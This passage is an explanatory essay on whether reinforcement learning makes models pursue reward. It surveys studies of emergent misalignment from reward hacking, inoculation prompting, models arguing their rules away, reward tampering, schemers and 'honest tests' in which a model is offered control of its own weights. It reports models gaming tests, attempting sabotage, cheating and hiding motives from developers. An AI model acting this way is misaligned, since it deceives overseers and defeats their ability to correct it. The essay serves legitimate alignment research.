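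*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a similar effect with actual reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to game tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to game the tests and also began doing harmful things that nobody had rewarded, including attempting sabotage. When the training prompts described gaming the tests as acceptable, the model still learned to do it but did not develop the wider harmful behavior.

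This comes closer to Turner's claim than the supervised experiments, because the model produced its own answers and reward strengthened them. Models rewarded for similar acts behaved differently elsewhere, depending on whether they had permission for those acts. On Turner's view, reward strengthened something like "do what they said I could do" in the model with permission and "get away with cheating" in the model without it. That reading is plausible, but it is inferred from the models' behaviour.

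### Where inoculation fails

Later work found that an inoculated model may keep the bad behaviour and show it only in some situations. *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4.1 and the same "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, and reported that the inoculated model gave misaligned answers under various system prompts, including a benign one. Tan and colleagues had already noticed, but could not explain, that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could bring the misalignment back, although they had never used it in training and it does not ask for hostility.

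The inoculation prompt therefore seems to tie some of what the model learns to a kind of situation, which can be broader than the researchers intended. For this reason, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as only a partial remedy. In a related result, Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models became more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to. Early tests also suggested that the protection weakens over longer training, perhaps because the model stops interpreting the instruction as it first did.

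It also matters how the model receives the permission. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to give it in advance by training a model on documents that describe gaming tests as acceptable. According to Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model learned to game tests. A general belief that something is acceptable is evidently less effective than a statement in the prompt at the moment of the act. This may be because the belief plays no part in producing the act, so it does not change what training strengthens. The documents may also have taught the model to repeat a claim without applying it to its own behaviour.

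### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

If reward builds on the thoughts a learner already has, a model with firm values might resist training that rewards acting against them, because it would avoid the acts that earn the reward. Khursheed and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public parameters. They trained it to follow a written constitution with five rules. Three required it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easy to check whether the model had learned the constitution. The training used synthetic documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which a language model judged whether each answer followed the constitution.

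The trained models almost always followed the constitution, choosing the listed cheeses and the American company. The researchers then rewarded them for breaking a rule.

In one experiment, they rewarded harmful answers when a certain cue was present and penalized them otherwise. They tracked how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to new requests with the cue:

| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
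|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b as released | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Trained on a constitution | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |

The constitution slowed the change but had little effect on the end result. The delay did not come from the rule against harm. A model trained on a constitution without that rule gave harmful answers to 59% of requests after 60 steps, within the range of the models that had the rule. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on the other requests in the same training slowed the change further, but harmful answers still reached 65% by the end.

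The programming experiment had a similar outcome. After the released gpt-oss-20b trained on tasks that a model could game, its rate of gaming rose from 3% to 38% on a set of problems whose tests contradict the instructions. Two models trained on a constitution reached 52% and 13%. The gap between them may be due to chance, since results varied considerably between runs. When the same two models trained instead on ordinary bug-fixing tasks with protected tests, their rates were 0.5% and 6.4%, so they learned to game mainly because they were rewarded for it.

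The rules still had some effect. On written tasks unlike the programming ones, the models trained on a constitution still gamed the grading about half as often as the released model given the same rewards. They also mostly kept their preference for the listed cheeses. Their preference for America often weakened, but this also happened when the training did not reward breaking any rule.

### Arguing a rule away

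By the end of training, 92% of the harmful answers from models with a constitution came after the model had argued that its rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was small or a crime was not violent. The figure for the released model was 34%, and it often gave no justification in its reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues call arguing this way motivated reasoning, meaning that the model argues towards a conclusion it is already inclined to reach.

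Models with a constitution raise the issue in about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, against 24% for the released model. This is only part of the difference, because among the answers in which a model raised the issue, those with a constitution narrowed the rule to exclude the request in about 72% of cases, against 25% for the released model.

The judges saw only the request and the final answer, so they did not reward these arguments directly. But the update after a rewarded answer also strengthens the reasoning that came before it, as we saw with REINFORCE. A model that habitually checks its rules can reach a harmful answer by deciding that the rule does not cover the case. If that answer is rewarded, the update also strengthens the excuse. The released model has less of this habit, so it can reach the same answer without an excuse. On this account, the same rewards taught different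 reasoning because the models started out with different thoughts.

A rival explanation is that the reward makes the model inclined to answer, and the reasoning before the answer is merely filler that sounds like its constitution. It could sound that way because part of the training had taught these models to consider their rules while reasoning. In one test, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a sentence about either checking the constitution or restating the problem, then let the model continue. The choice of sentence changed whether the model answered in 677 of 3,458 cases, or about 20%. In 524 of those, the model refused after the sentence about the constitution and answered after the other. The reasoning therefore has some influence on the answer, but a model inclined to answer usually still does so after a reminder of the rules.

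Two other studies support the same conclusion. Khursheed and colleagues report that Howe and Carroll (2025) found motivated reasoning when they placed a constitution in the prompt of a model that had already learned behaviour contrary to it. Colognese and Ward (2026) found more motivated reasoning in models that had learned to oppose cheating and then earned reward for cheating. Khursheed and colleagues themselves used only one fairly small model, trained it only once on each constitution, and describe the reward for harmful answers as very contrived.

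### Thoughts, acts and situations

These results rule out the simplest version of the view that reward strengthens only acts. Training on the same answers had different effects depending on the prompt, and models that learned the same insecure coding habit behaved differently from one another elsewhere.

A more careful version is easier to defend. Thorndike's law already ties a response to a situation, and a prompt is part of the situation. If a model learns to act maliciously when the prompt calls it malicious, we would expect it to do so less without that prompt, and to some extent with similar prompts. We can also count each sentence of written reasoning as an act. On that view, Azarbal's model simply learned to write about tests in a situation where it had seldom done so.

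The insecure code is the hardest case for this version to explain. The inoculated model wrote such code even without the prompt, so the habit had spread beyond its original situation, but the hostility mostly had not. To explain this difference, we seem to need something inside the model that represents what the code implies about its author. With that addition, this version is hard to distinguish from the claim that training strengthens thoughts.

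The experiments don't settle whether training strengthens the particular hidden computation that produced an act. A reader of Azarbal's post distinguished this claim from the one about written reasoning. The update makes the same tokens more likely through whatever parameter change does so most easily, and that change may not strengthen the computation that first produced them. The reader still thought the claim about hidden computation was largely true. But in these experiments, researchers inferred what training strengthened from what the models wrote and did, and in much of the work on inoculation, they supplied both the answers and the reason for them.

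The claim about written reasoning alone implies that it is difficult to keep a model from thinking about its grader. The prompt in Azarbal's experiment stated that the model would be rewarded only if it passed the tests, and training on honest code still made the model more likely to game them. A grader that checks only the final answer can therefore strengthen thoughts about grading even when it never rewards a bad answer.

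## What it would mean for an agent to pursue reward

A model that hardcodes the answers to a test earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. Some researchers take this as a sign that the model pursues reward. Turner doesn't, and much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of pursuing reward.

### The pizza choice test

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Suppose the diner from the pizza example had to choose between getting the reward signal in his brain without eating and eating the pizza without the signal. A reward optimizer would choose the signal. At an ordinary meal the diner gets both, so his meals don't show which he would choose.

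The test concerns what an agent chooses, however it makes the choice. Turner allows that a reward optimizer might have no internal representation of reward and might never search for ways to get it. A robot that had learned to press its own reward button at every opportunity could count, even if it did not know what the button did. Turner also expects capable agents to have some weaker values concerning reward, and denies only that their main aim will be reward for its own sake.

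The result of the test depends on what we count as the task. If a model earns reward by writing a special case to pass a wrong test, it has taken reward without doing what the user wanted, which looks like what a reward optimizer would do. But the model might only be pursuing passing tests. To find out, we would have to offer it passing tests without reward, or reward with failing tests.

In a footnote, Turner applies a similar test to people. He thinks most would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were very hungry and needed the calories. He concludes that pleasure usually motivates people to some extent. This seems to conflict with his view that people care about things in the world more than about a signal in their brains. But pleasure may not be that signal. Neuroscientists often identify the brain's learning signal with reward prediction error, the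 difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to reward prediction error, but doubts that they are the same.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be the process that supplies reward in training, a process that scores a test, or a monitor that watches a model in use. A model is a reward-seeker in this sense if it acts differently when it comes to believe that the grader rewards something different, even if it doesn't prefer reward to everything else.

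This definition is stricter than Turner's in requiring the model to have some idea of its grader. It excludes the robot that presses its button without understanding it. It also excludes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly and hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues admit that the boundary is blurred, because awareness of a grader comes in degrees.

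They also treat reward-seeking as specific to a kind of task. A model might rely on habits for pleasing users when it chats, but think about graders when it works on programming tasks that resemble its training. A model that thinks about a grader isn't necessarily seeking reward, since it could then ignore what the grader would reward.

One of their tests shows how the definitions differ. The user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request show that a grader rewards even ones. A model that answers with an even number has followed the grader instead of the user, so it is seeking reward in their sense. It has also gotten reward without completing the task, so if it did this reliably on many kinds of task, it would seem to meet Turner's 2022 definition. But it would not meet the requirement Turner added when he later turned his claim into dated predictions, which is that the system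 must try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving the process that assigns it.

### Reward, return and influence

In *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Alex Mallen argues that reward is only one of several closely related things an agent might want. Mallen borrows the word "fitness" from evolution. A motivation is fit if it still influences the model's behaviour in deployment, when people use the model after training. The model's actions lead to reward, reward strengthens whatever produced the actions, and developers then choose which model to deploy. A fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment, or something that comes shortly before it in this chain.

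The most familiar kind of reward-seeking agent pursues reward on the current episode. Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so it can be shorter than a conversation. If developers give a model a separate reward for confessing that it cheated, the confession is a new episode, and a model of this kind has no reason to hide the cheating to protect its earlier reward. If it found a bug that let it overwrite the number used for training, it would do so even if the tests failed and the score in the logs stayed low.

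An agent could instead care only about the return on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. Suppose developers score a model's plan and its code separately, and use each score to train only that part. Plan A scores 0.9 but leads to code that scores 0.2, while plan B scores 0.6 and leads to code that scores 0.9. An agent that wants the highest total chooses plan B, which totals 1.5 compared with 1.1 for plan A. An agent that cares only about the return on its current action chooses plan A, because the code's score doesn't affect the training of the plan. If the only reward comes at the end of the answer, as is usual for language models, every action has the same return and the two agents behave identically.

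Other agents might want influence in deployment and would give up reward to get it. Mallen expects them to be harder to notice than agents that want reward. An "honest test" might reveal agents of the latter kind. Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated system. An agent that wants reward on the episode should set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows the developers may then refuse to deploy it. An agent that wants influence should decline, because accepting would expose it.

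The test works only if the model believes the offer. It might suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves, then train it not to do so again. Mallen adds that a model that had always pursued reward might still decline, because it would be natural for it to avoid being noticed and replaced. He expects real models to have mixtures of these motives.

It's also unclear what such agents would do after training, when there is often no reward to pursue. Mallen distinguishes agents that always act as though they might still be in training, however strong the evidence against it, from agents whose other motives take over as they become confident that training has ended. If those other motives are good, the second kind of agent might behave better after training than during it.

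### Wanting reward as an end or as a means

A model might please its grader because it wants the grader's approval, or because a low score could lead its developers to change it. Højmark and colleagues count both cases as reward-seeking, since in both the model does what it believes the grader rewards when the grader is present. Turner's 2022 claim concerns only a model that wants reward for its own sake.

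Mallen's fitness-seekers want reward, return or influence for its own sake. He calls an agent a "schemer" if it wants influence in order to bring about some later result, such as having power decades from now. A schemer and a reward-seeker might both score perfectly in training, but the schemer has no reason to keep pleasing graders once they can no longer affect its plans. An agent that wants reward for its own sake might still try to take over the process that issues it.

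Reward tampering doesn't prove that an agent wants reward as an end. Turner imagines a robot that people reward, by pressing a button, for putting away trash. Pope remarks that the robot would probably want control of the button, if only to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it didn't endorse. Such a robot would tamper with its reward to keep caring about trash. An agent that wanted only reward, on the other hand, might never tamper with it if doing its tasks were the only way it knew to get any.

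### How "reward hacking" came to mean several things

In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner traces some of the confusion to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 used "reward hacking" for two different behaviours. One, which Turner calls reward optimization, is trying to increase the reward number for its own sake. His examples are an AI that overwrites its reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number, and one that searches for whatever input its reward model would score highest. The other is specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers to a test.

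Later definitions concentrated on the gap between what designers reward and what they want. DeepMind (2020) described specification gaming as exploiting a loophole in the specification at the expense of the intended outcome, and blamed the specification instead of the learning algorithm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave what they called the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare the reward that designers use, the proxy, with the true reward that would express what they want. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. If J′ is a policy's expected proxy return and J is its expected true return, the proxy is unhackable when there are no two policies π₁ and π₂ with

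J′(π₂) > J′(π₁) and J(π₂) < J(π₁)

In other words, a policy that scores higher on the proxy never scores lower on the true reward. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so the boat that circles for points and an agent that takes over its scoring program are both reward hacking.

People have since applied the phrase "reward hacking" to models that cheat when there may be no reward at all. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used it in *recent frontier models are reward hacking* to describe OpenAI's o3, which had made a script look very fast by computing the answer in advance and storing it. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objects to this usage in *steve2152's Shortform*. He defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning by strategies that whoever set up the reward did not want, and asks why people call o3's lying and cheating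 by that name. If a finished model deletes a customer's failing test, no learning process rewards it for doing so.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests a different division. In "task gaming", the model knows about some measure of success, such as a set of tests, and satisfies it instead of doing what the user wants, whether or not the model was trained on that measure. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training rewards something the designers didn't want. The two often occur together, as when training rewards a model for cheating on tests. But a model that has learned to flatter people because they rated flattery highly may not be gaming any task.

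Some cases are hard to place even with careful definitions. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* has a separate category for agents that tamper with the inputs to a reward function, so that the function receives the inputs it would receive if the agent had done the task. In the LessWrong discussion of Turner's later essay, one reader described a model that was told to minimise computing time and overwrote the timer to return zero. The reader thought this looked more like hacking the reward than gaming a specification. Another thought the timer was an input to the reward function, much like a camera, but agreed that there are probably borderline cases.

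### Is the claim too narrow to matter?

Turner argues that hardcoded answers do not count against his 2022 claim, because a model that hardcodes them has found an unintended way to pass the tests but has not shown that it would prefer the reward number to passing tests. He admits that he nearly conceded the point and had drafted a post saying that some of his predictions were wrong. He also recalls an argument with the researcher John Wentworth, who complained that Turner's plan for training an AI to care about diamonds didn't explain why the AI would not game the specification. Turner often cited his essay on reward but did not cite it in his reply to Wentworth, which suggests that he had not meant it to cover specification gaming.

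This is a fair account of what he meant, but it makes the claim less important. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* had already observed that the claim becomes more obvious and somewhat less interesting when stated precisely. In the discussion of the later essay, a reader objected that specification gaming is practically equivalent to "true" reward optimization, except in rare cases where the AI can overwrite the number in the computer's memory. After deployment there would presumably be no number to overwrite.

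Another reader replied that the difference should change what developers do. Developers who were confident that a model would pursue the true reward signal could worry less about whether it had learned some other goal and concentrate on making the reward function harder to exploit. The objector accepted that future models would likely keep learning from reward while people use them.

Turner's answer is indirect. He says he wrote the 2022 essay to correct the view that reinforcement learning produces reward optimizers by definition, and that specification gaming was not part of that argument. He adds that we need to study how models are trained to find out why they try to look good. His answer explains why the claim was worth making in 2022 better than it explains why the claim matters now.

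Mallen gives a better reason to keep the distinction. He excludes models that merely hardcode answers from his category of fitness-seekers, and suspects that these models are less dangerous because they are less ambitious and may behave coherently only in familiar circumstances. An honest test might also distinguish them from fitness-seekers, since a habit of hardcoding gives a model no reason to seize control of its training.

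However, some models fall between these extremes. One reader thinks o3 wants to "solve the task" and will sometimes do strange things that training never rewarded, as long as they fit its idea of a solution. He doubts o3 would bypass its tasks to get the reward directly, but he thinks a stronger desire to solve the task could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as reward optimization would. If he is right, Turner's claim could be true but provide little reassurance.

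### Five cases

The definitions give different answers about the same behaviour, and often the behaviour alone isn't enough to apply them:

| Case | Reward optimizer? | Reward-seeker? | Fitness-seeker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model hardcodes test outputs | Not on this evidence | Only if beliefs about the grader lead it to do so | Not if it is just a habit |
| A model reads the grading script | Not on this evidence | Yes, if it then follows the grader instead of the user | Possibly |
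| A model edits its score | Yes, if it reliably prefers a high score to doing the task | Yes, if it does so to satisfy the grader | Yes, if it wants the reward or influence as an end |
| A model writes honest code because it thinks the grader rewards honesty | Unclear until honesty and reward conflict | Yes | Yes, unless it wants reward only as a means |
| A person eats for pleasure | Only if pleasure is the reward signal and the person's main aim | No, since there is no grader | Not in Mallen's sense |

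The honest programmer may be the most troubling case because nothing is wrong with its work. Højmark and colleagues would call it a reward-seeker, but a developer who read only its code would conclude that it was behaving as intended.

### Why behaviour alone often can't settle it

A model that cares about the developers' wishes and a model that cares about the grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. More training on such tasks doesn't separate them, since both earn the reward. Researchers can create a conflict by telling a model that the grader and the user want different things, but a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model sides with users because it thinks graders will reward that choice. It looks loyal to users, but its written reasoning suggests that it is seeking reward.

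They therefore try to change what the model believes about its grader without mentioning this in the prompt. They train copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what the grader rewards, and check whether the copies behave differently.

Even this can mislead, because a helpful model that learns that graders prefer a certain style of code may infer that users prefer it too. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law favoured a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The later documents therefore described graders whose preferences differed from those of users or developers. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers one style and users prefer another, and a second copy learns the reverse. If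 each copy follows the grader, a wish to help users can't easily explain the result.

Written reasoning might seem to provide more direct evidence. But Turner gives four possible readings of a model that writes that it should do something to get a higher reward:

- It may be using "reward" loosely, to mean doing well.
- It may be repeating a pattern from pretraining, where it read about AI systems that reason about reward.
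- It may want reward as a means to some other goal.
- It may want reward as an end, which is the possibility his 2022 essay argued against.

Changing a model's beliefs about the grader can help tell some of these cases apart. A model that only uses the word "reward" loosely has no particular reason to do what the grader rewards when the user wants something else. A model that imitates stories about AI is harder to classify, because it might act out the part as well as talk about it, and then its behaviour would also depend on the grader. This method can't distinguish wanting reward as a means from wanting it as an end. An honest test might, if the model believed the offer of reward and accepting it meant giving up whatever else the model wanted.

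A model that never mentions reward may still be pursuing it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, and that even when it writes about them, its reasoning often doesn't clearly lead to its final action.

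## The argument that trained agents need not pursue reward

Turner supports his claim mainly with the example of a robot that puts away trash. A person watches it and presses a button each time a piece of trash goes into the bin, and the button sends reward to the learning process. Turner asks why the robot would want to press the button itself if it eventually learned how the button works and was free to press it.

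His argument has three premises:

1. Reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it.
2. Early in training, those thoughts are about the task, such as "there is trash in front of me, so grab it".
3. Once the robot cares about putting trash away, it can foresee that pressing the button would strengthen its decision to press the button. It would come to care about the button and put away less trash, so it declines.

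He concludes that reward will not become the robot's main aim. He doesn't rule out agents that want reward strongly, because some people seem to, but he thinks we shouldn't expect them by default.

The first premise is roughly true of policy gradient methods, as we saw with REINFORCE. Most of the dispute is about the other two premises and whether selection for high reward would eventually make them false.

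### What the robot thinks about early on

To put trash away, the robot's network has to tell trash from floor, so it contains features representing trash that the updates can build on. Similarly, an agent that earns reward for moving right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there, has to compute something about exits and walls. Turner argues that nothing comparable forces an agent to compute anything about the reward number in its trainer's computer.

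In 2022 Turner answered the objection that the robot might still start out with thoughts like "if putting trash away will lead to reward, grab it". He saw no reason to expect this, just as he saw no reason to expect a robot working in a blue room to start out thinking "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, grab it".

The comparison with blue walls is weaker than it looks, because reward is present whenever credit is given, whatever the room. Experience of other rooms can undo the credit given to blue walls, as with the grabbing robot. Turner noticed a version of this problem in agents that train on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Every task could strengthen thoughts about reward, while thoughts about walls or rhymes would be strengthened only by their own tasks. He replied that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the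 rewarded activities.

The premise also depends on the agent knowing nothing about reward at the start. Turner has since withdrawn it for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

### Would the robot leave the button alone?

The third premise requires the robot to care about trash and understand the button before it has pressed the button much. If it bumps into the button while exploring, the update makes it more likely to press again, and it doesn't yet know enough to avoid this. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict what pressing would do to it, which he compares to keeping cocaine out of a child's crib.

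This makes the argument partly a recommendation about training. The recommendation works for a physical button that the designers can put in another room, but it's less clear what to do when the task itself offers a way to get unearned reward. For example, a programming model is exposed to flaws in its tests from the start of training.

The premise also assumes that avoiding reward protects what the robot cares about. Suppose an agent has always earned a reward of 1 for raspberries, and now a maze contains a blueberry worth 100. On Turner's account, an agent that understands its training should avoid the blueberry, because eating it would strengthen its interest in blueberries and it would then collect fewer raspberries.

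One reader of Turner's essay noticed that *Risks from Learned Optimization* seems to predict the opposite. In that paper, an agent that understands its training earns as much reward as it can so that training won't change its goals. It would eat the blueberry now so that it could pursue raspberries later.

The two predictions assume different kinds of learning. If training compares whole policies and keeps those that score highest, a raspberry lover survives by scoring highly. If each reward strengthens the particular desire that led to it, the raspberry lover does better by avoiding rewards for anything else. Policy gradient training seems to combine features of both, since it strengthens whatever was active, including the thought "I am doing this for the raspberries". A trash robot with that kind of foresight might press the button often while still caring about trash.

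### Selection for high reward

The most common argument against Turner is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so we should expect agents that want it. He first replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people's main aim is genetic fitness, because evolution selected for it. Hubinger and Mikulik also used the example of evolution.

The example refutes the inference as a general rule, but it's weak evidence about what usually happens. One reader replied that people do have a fairly strong desire for children and grandchildren who thrive, and that more selection would make this desire stronger. It's also unclear how much we can learn about trained networks from humans, because human brains may have sources of motivation other than reinforcement.

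Turner's second reply is that selection for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes with it. If the robot gets reward exactly when trash goes into the bin, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for getting trash into the bin. A robot that pursues reward therefore has no advantage over one that pursues a clean floor. Turner expects training to find an agent that pursues a past correlate of reward before it finds one that pursues reward itself. He expects the first kind of agent to resist further change, for the reasons given in the third premise.

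This reply is correct when reward and the task coincide, but they seldom do. For example, the person pressing the reward button may look away or mistake a dropped glove for trash. An agent trained on people's ratings can almost always get slightly higher ratings by asking which answer the rater will like most than by asking which answer is best. The reader who raised this point argued that training will therefore tend, over time, to favor policies such as "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" if the agent has a sophisticated understanding of the world.

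Turner answered that a higher score explains why training *should* find such a policy but not how it would. Other pressures, such as a bias towards simple networks, might also lead training to keep a slightly less rewarding policy. And trained agents often fall short of the highest reward even on the tasks they trained on. If AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, could earn a million extra points through a sequence of 300 precise but otherwise useless actions, it would almost certainly never find the sequence, so training could not reinforce it.

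Still, if one thought consistently leads to more reward than another, that is a good reason to expect training to move toward it. How much this matters depends on how rare that thought is and how long training lasts.

### How long a head start lasts

We can show this by changing the rewards in the example with three thoughts. Wandering still earns 0, but "drop the trash in the bin" now earns 0.6 on average, because the person at the button doesn't always notice when the robot does it. "Do what earns reward" earns 1, because a robot with this thought also makes sure the person is watching.

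With the same starting probabilities as before, the average reward V is 0.499 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.3004. Each thought's score changes by p(R − V) in an average step, which gives:

| Thought | Probability before | Reward | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drop the trash in the bin" | 0.499 | 0.6 | +0.1495 | 0.573 |
| "Wander" | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1502 | 0.426 |
| "Do what earns reward" | 0.001 | 1 | +0.0007 | 0.00099 |

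The thought about reward becomes rarer although it earns the most. If we keep repeating the average step, the thought's probability falls to about 0.00006 after 1,000 steps and reaches a low of about 0.00002 after roughly 40,000.

The trend then reverses because the robot now hardly ever wanders, which brings the average reward very close to 0.6. The thought about trash earns almost no more than average, while the thought about reward still earns 0.4 more. The probability of the thought about reward rises very slowly at first and then abruptly, overtaking that of the thought about trash after roughly 155,000 steps.

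How soon the thought about reward takes over depends heavily on how common it is at the start. If it starts at 0.01 instead of 0.001, with the difference taken from the thought about trash, it takes over after roughly 1,500 steps, about a hundred times sooner.

These figures describe average steps, but a real robot can strengthen a thought only when it has the thought. If it made one attempt per step and its probabilities followed the average path, it would have about a one-in-three chance of thinking about reward at least once in its first 10,000 attempts. Once the thought about trash dominates, thinking about reward once roughly doubles the probability of thinking about it again. So the better-rewarded thought eventually dominates if the robot has it often enough, but many runs would end long before that.

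An agent's early thoughts can therefore determine what it thinks for a very long time, even when the rewards eventually favour something else. The example leaves out the third premise, because this robot cannot foresee what training will do to it and so cannot resist it.

### Convergence theorems and exploration

Convergence theorems give conditions under which a learning method is guaranteed to reach the policy with the highest return. If these theorems applied to real agents, an early preference for the task couldn't last.

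Turner illustrates them with value iteration, which repeatedly updates a table of value estimates like the one in the maze example. Suppose the maze robot could reach a door worth 1 on its next step, or a prize worth 1,000 on its fiftieth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prize is currently worth 1,000 × 0.9⁴⁹, or about 5.7. Once enough updates have carried the prize's value back to the robot's position, the robot passes up the door and heads for the prize. In Turner's version, a drug that a person would find extremely rewarding is on the other side of the world, and after enough updates the person flies there to get it.

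Value iteration can do this because it starts with a full description of the maze. A learner without one has to discover the prize, and the usual guarantees require it to try every action in every situation repeatedly. Turner points out that no real agent can do this. A robot that tried everything would soon drive down a flight of stairs, and a person would end up dead or addicted. An agent that chooses its own experiences can also avoid situations that would change it, so it may never collect the data it would need to learn to want the button. He concludes that these guarantees do not apply "even in spirit".

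He is right that the theorems don't show that a trained robot will seize its button. But the need to explore protects much better against an agent taking over the reward channel than against it learning what pleases the grader. Exploration is an obstacle only if the agent has to do something unusual to find out that reward and the task differ. When a grader makes ordinary mistakes, the agent finds this out while doing its job. A model that writes thousands of essays will sometimes include flattery, and if the grader likes flattery, training can strengthen it without any search for exotic strategies.

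Another reader doubted that an agent could be clever enough to avoid the blueberry and still not want it. If it can predict that the blueberry will cause a large update, it can also predict a large reward, and a sensible planner would go and get it. The reader expected EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, to do this. A defender of Turner replied that an agent can predict reward without being steered by it, just as people can predict that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. Who is right about a given agent depends on what the agent uses to score its plans.

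### Agents that plan

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern takes this objection further, arguing that Turner's claim covers only a narrow class of methods, those that train a policy without a world model, and fails for agents that plan.

Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealized planner, would maximize reward. He says it would kill its operators and then take over its reward channel, unless its reward were something like a constant.

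Programs that play board games are harder to classify. They use tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves, the replies to those moves, and so on. One answer to the LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* explains how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, chooses which move to examine next:

a = argmax [Q(s, a) + u(s, a)]

Here s is the position and a is a possible move. Q is the average estimated result of the positions the search has examined after that move, and u is a bonus that steers the search toward moves it has examined less. AlphaGo estimates the result of a position partly with a neural network that predicts the winner and partly by quickly playing games out to the end, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The search therefore combines predicted reward with the reward function itself.

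Turner accepts that a program optimizes reward if most of its skill comes from searching directly for reward. He doesn't accept that this describes AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which judges most positions with a trained network. That network might have learned to favour something that went along with winning, such as capturing pieces. AlphaZero also plays very well even when it doesn't search. Turner suggests that whether a program optimizes reward probably depends on how much of its computation comes from search while it is running.

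Gwern replies that the network is only a shortcut for the search. If the network overvalues captures, looking further ahead reveals that some captures lose the game, and the program stops making them. With enough search, the true results at the ends of games would replace the network's estimates. He also points out that such programs give up pieces or territory to make victory safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind, because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

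This is good evidence that AlphaZero pursues victory and doesn't merely repeat moves that worked before, but it isn't evidence that AlphaZero would choose to get reward without doing the task, because victory and reward are the same thing in its world. Its search covers the board but not the computer that records the score. The behaviour that worries people about AIXI would require a planner that models its own reward channel and scores its plans by what comes through that channel. Gwern's argument suggests that such a planner would pursue reward, and Turner's answer gives little reason to doubt it.

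### Planners that training builds by itself

Gwern's second objection is that a simple learning process can produce a network that plans or does something equivalent. This applies even to the methods Turner had in mind. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, he gives an example with two levers, one that yields a reward of 1 and one that yields nothing.

Suppose we use REINFORCE to train a small network that receives no input and only chooses a lever. The left lever gives reward, so the network learns to pull left. If we stop training and move the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left forever. Gwern agrees that this network does not pursue reward.

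Now suppose that we train a network with a memory, give it the history of its rewards as input, and swap the levers from time to time. This network learns to treat a run of failures as evidence of a swap. After training stops, it might pull the wrong lever five times and then switch to the other, even though its parameters haven't changed. It has learned how to find the lever that gives reward. If we also gave it a sign showing which lever gives reward, it could learn to follow the sign and switch without a single failure.

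Gwern uses evolution to make the same point. Evolution cannot plan or picture its environment, yet it produced people who can do both, and who try to win when they play Go. So a learned system may pursue reward even though the process that trained it doesn't. Turner's evolutionary argument is the reverse of this one, and is also valid. Turner shows that selecting for something need not produce a system that wants it.

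The lever network has two advantages that a trash robot may lack. It receives its rewards as input, and the lever that gives the reward keeps changing during training, so no fixed habit works as well as following the reward. A language model usually doesn't receive its reward as input, although it can often infer from the task what its grader will reward. Gwern himself thinks there is no sharp line between the two kinds of learner, and that the result depends on the environment, the data and the amount of computation. He adds that planning takes a lot of computation, so training may also replace a planner with a habit that takes less.

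Turner responds that he analysed only the simpler methods, but that with other methods we still have to ask which computations training has built and what they pursue. That is sensible advice, but it's much weaker than the claim that reward will not be the main aim of trained agents. People also plan, and most say they would refuse a life of simulated pleasure, so an agent's ability to plan doesn't by itself mean that it will pursue reward.

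### What the researchers are aiming for

The argument may also stop holding for a less technical reason. The 2023 reply to Turner points out that capabilities researchers compare algorithms by how much reward the resulting policies earn, how little data and computing power the algorithms need, and how many tasks they can handle. If current methods leave an agent attached to a second-best habit, researchers will count that as a defect and try to fix it.

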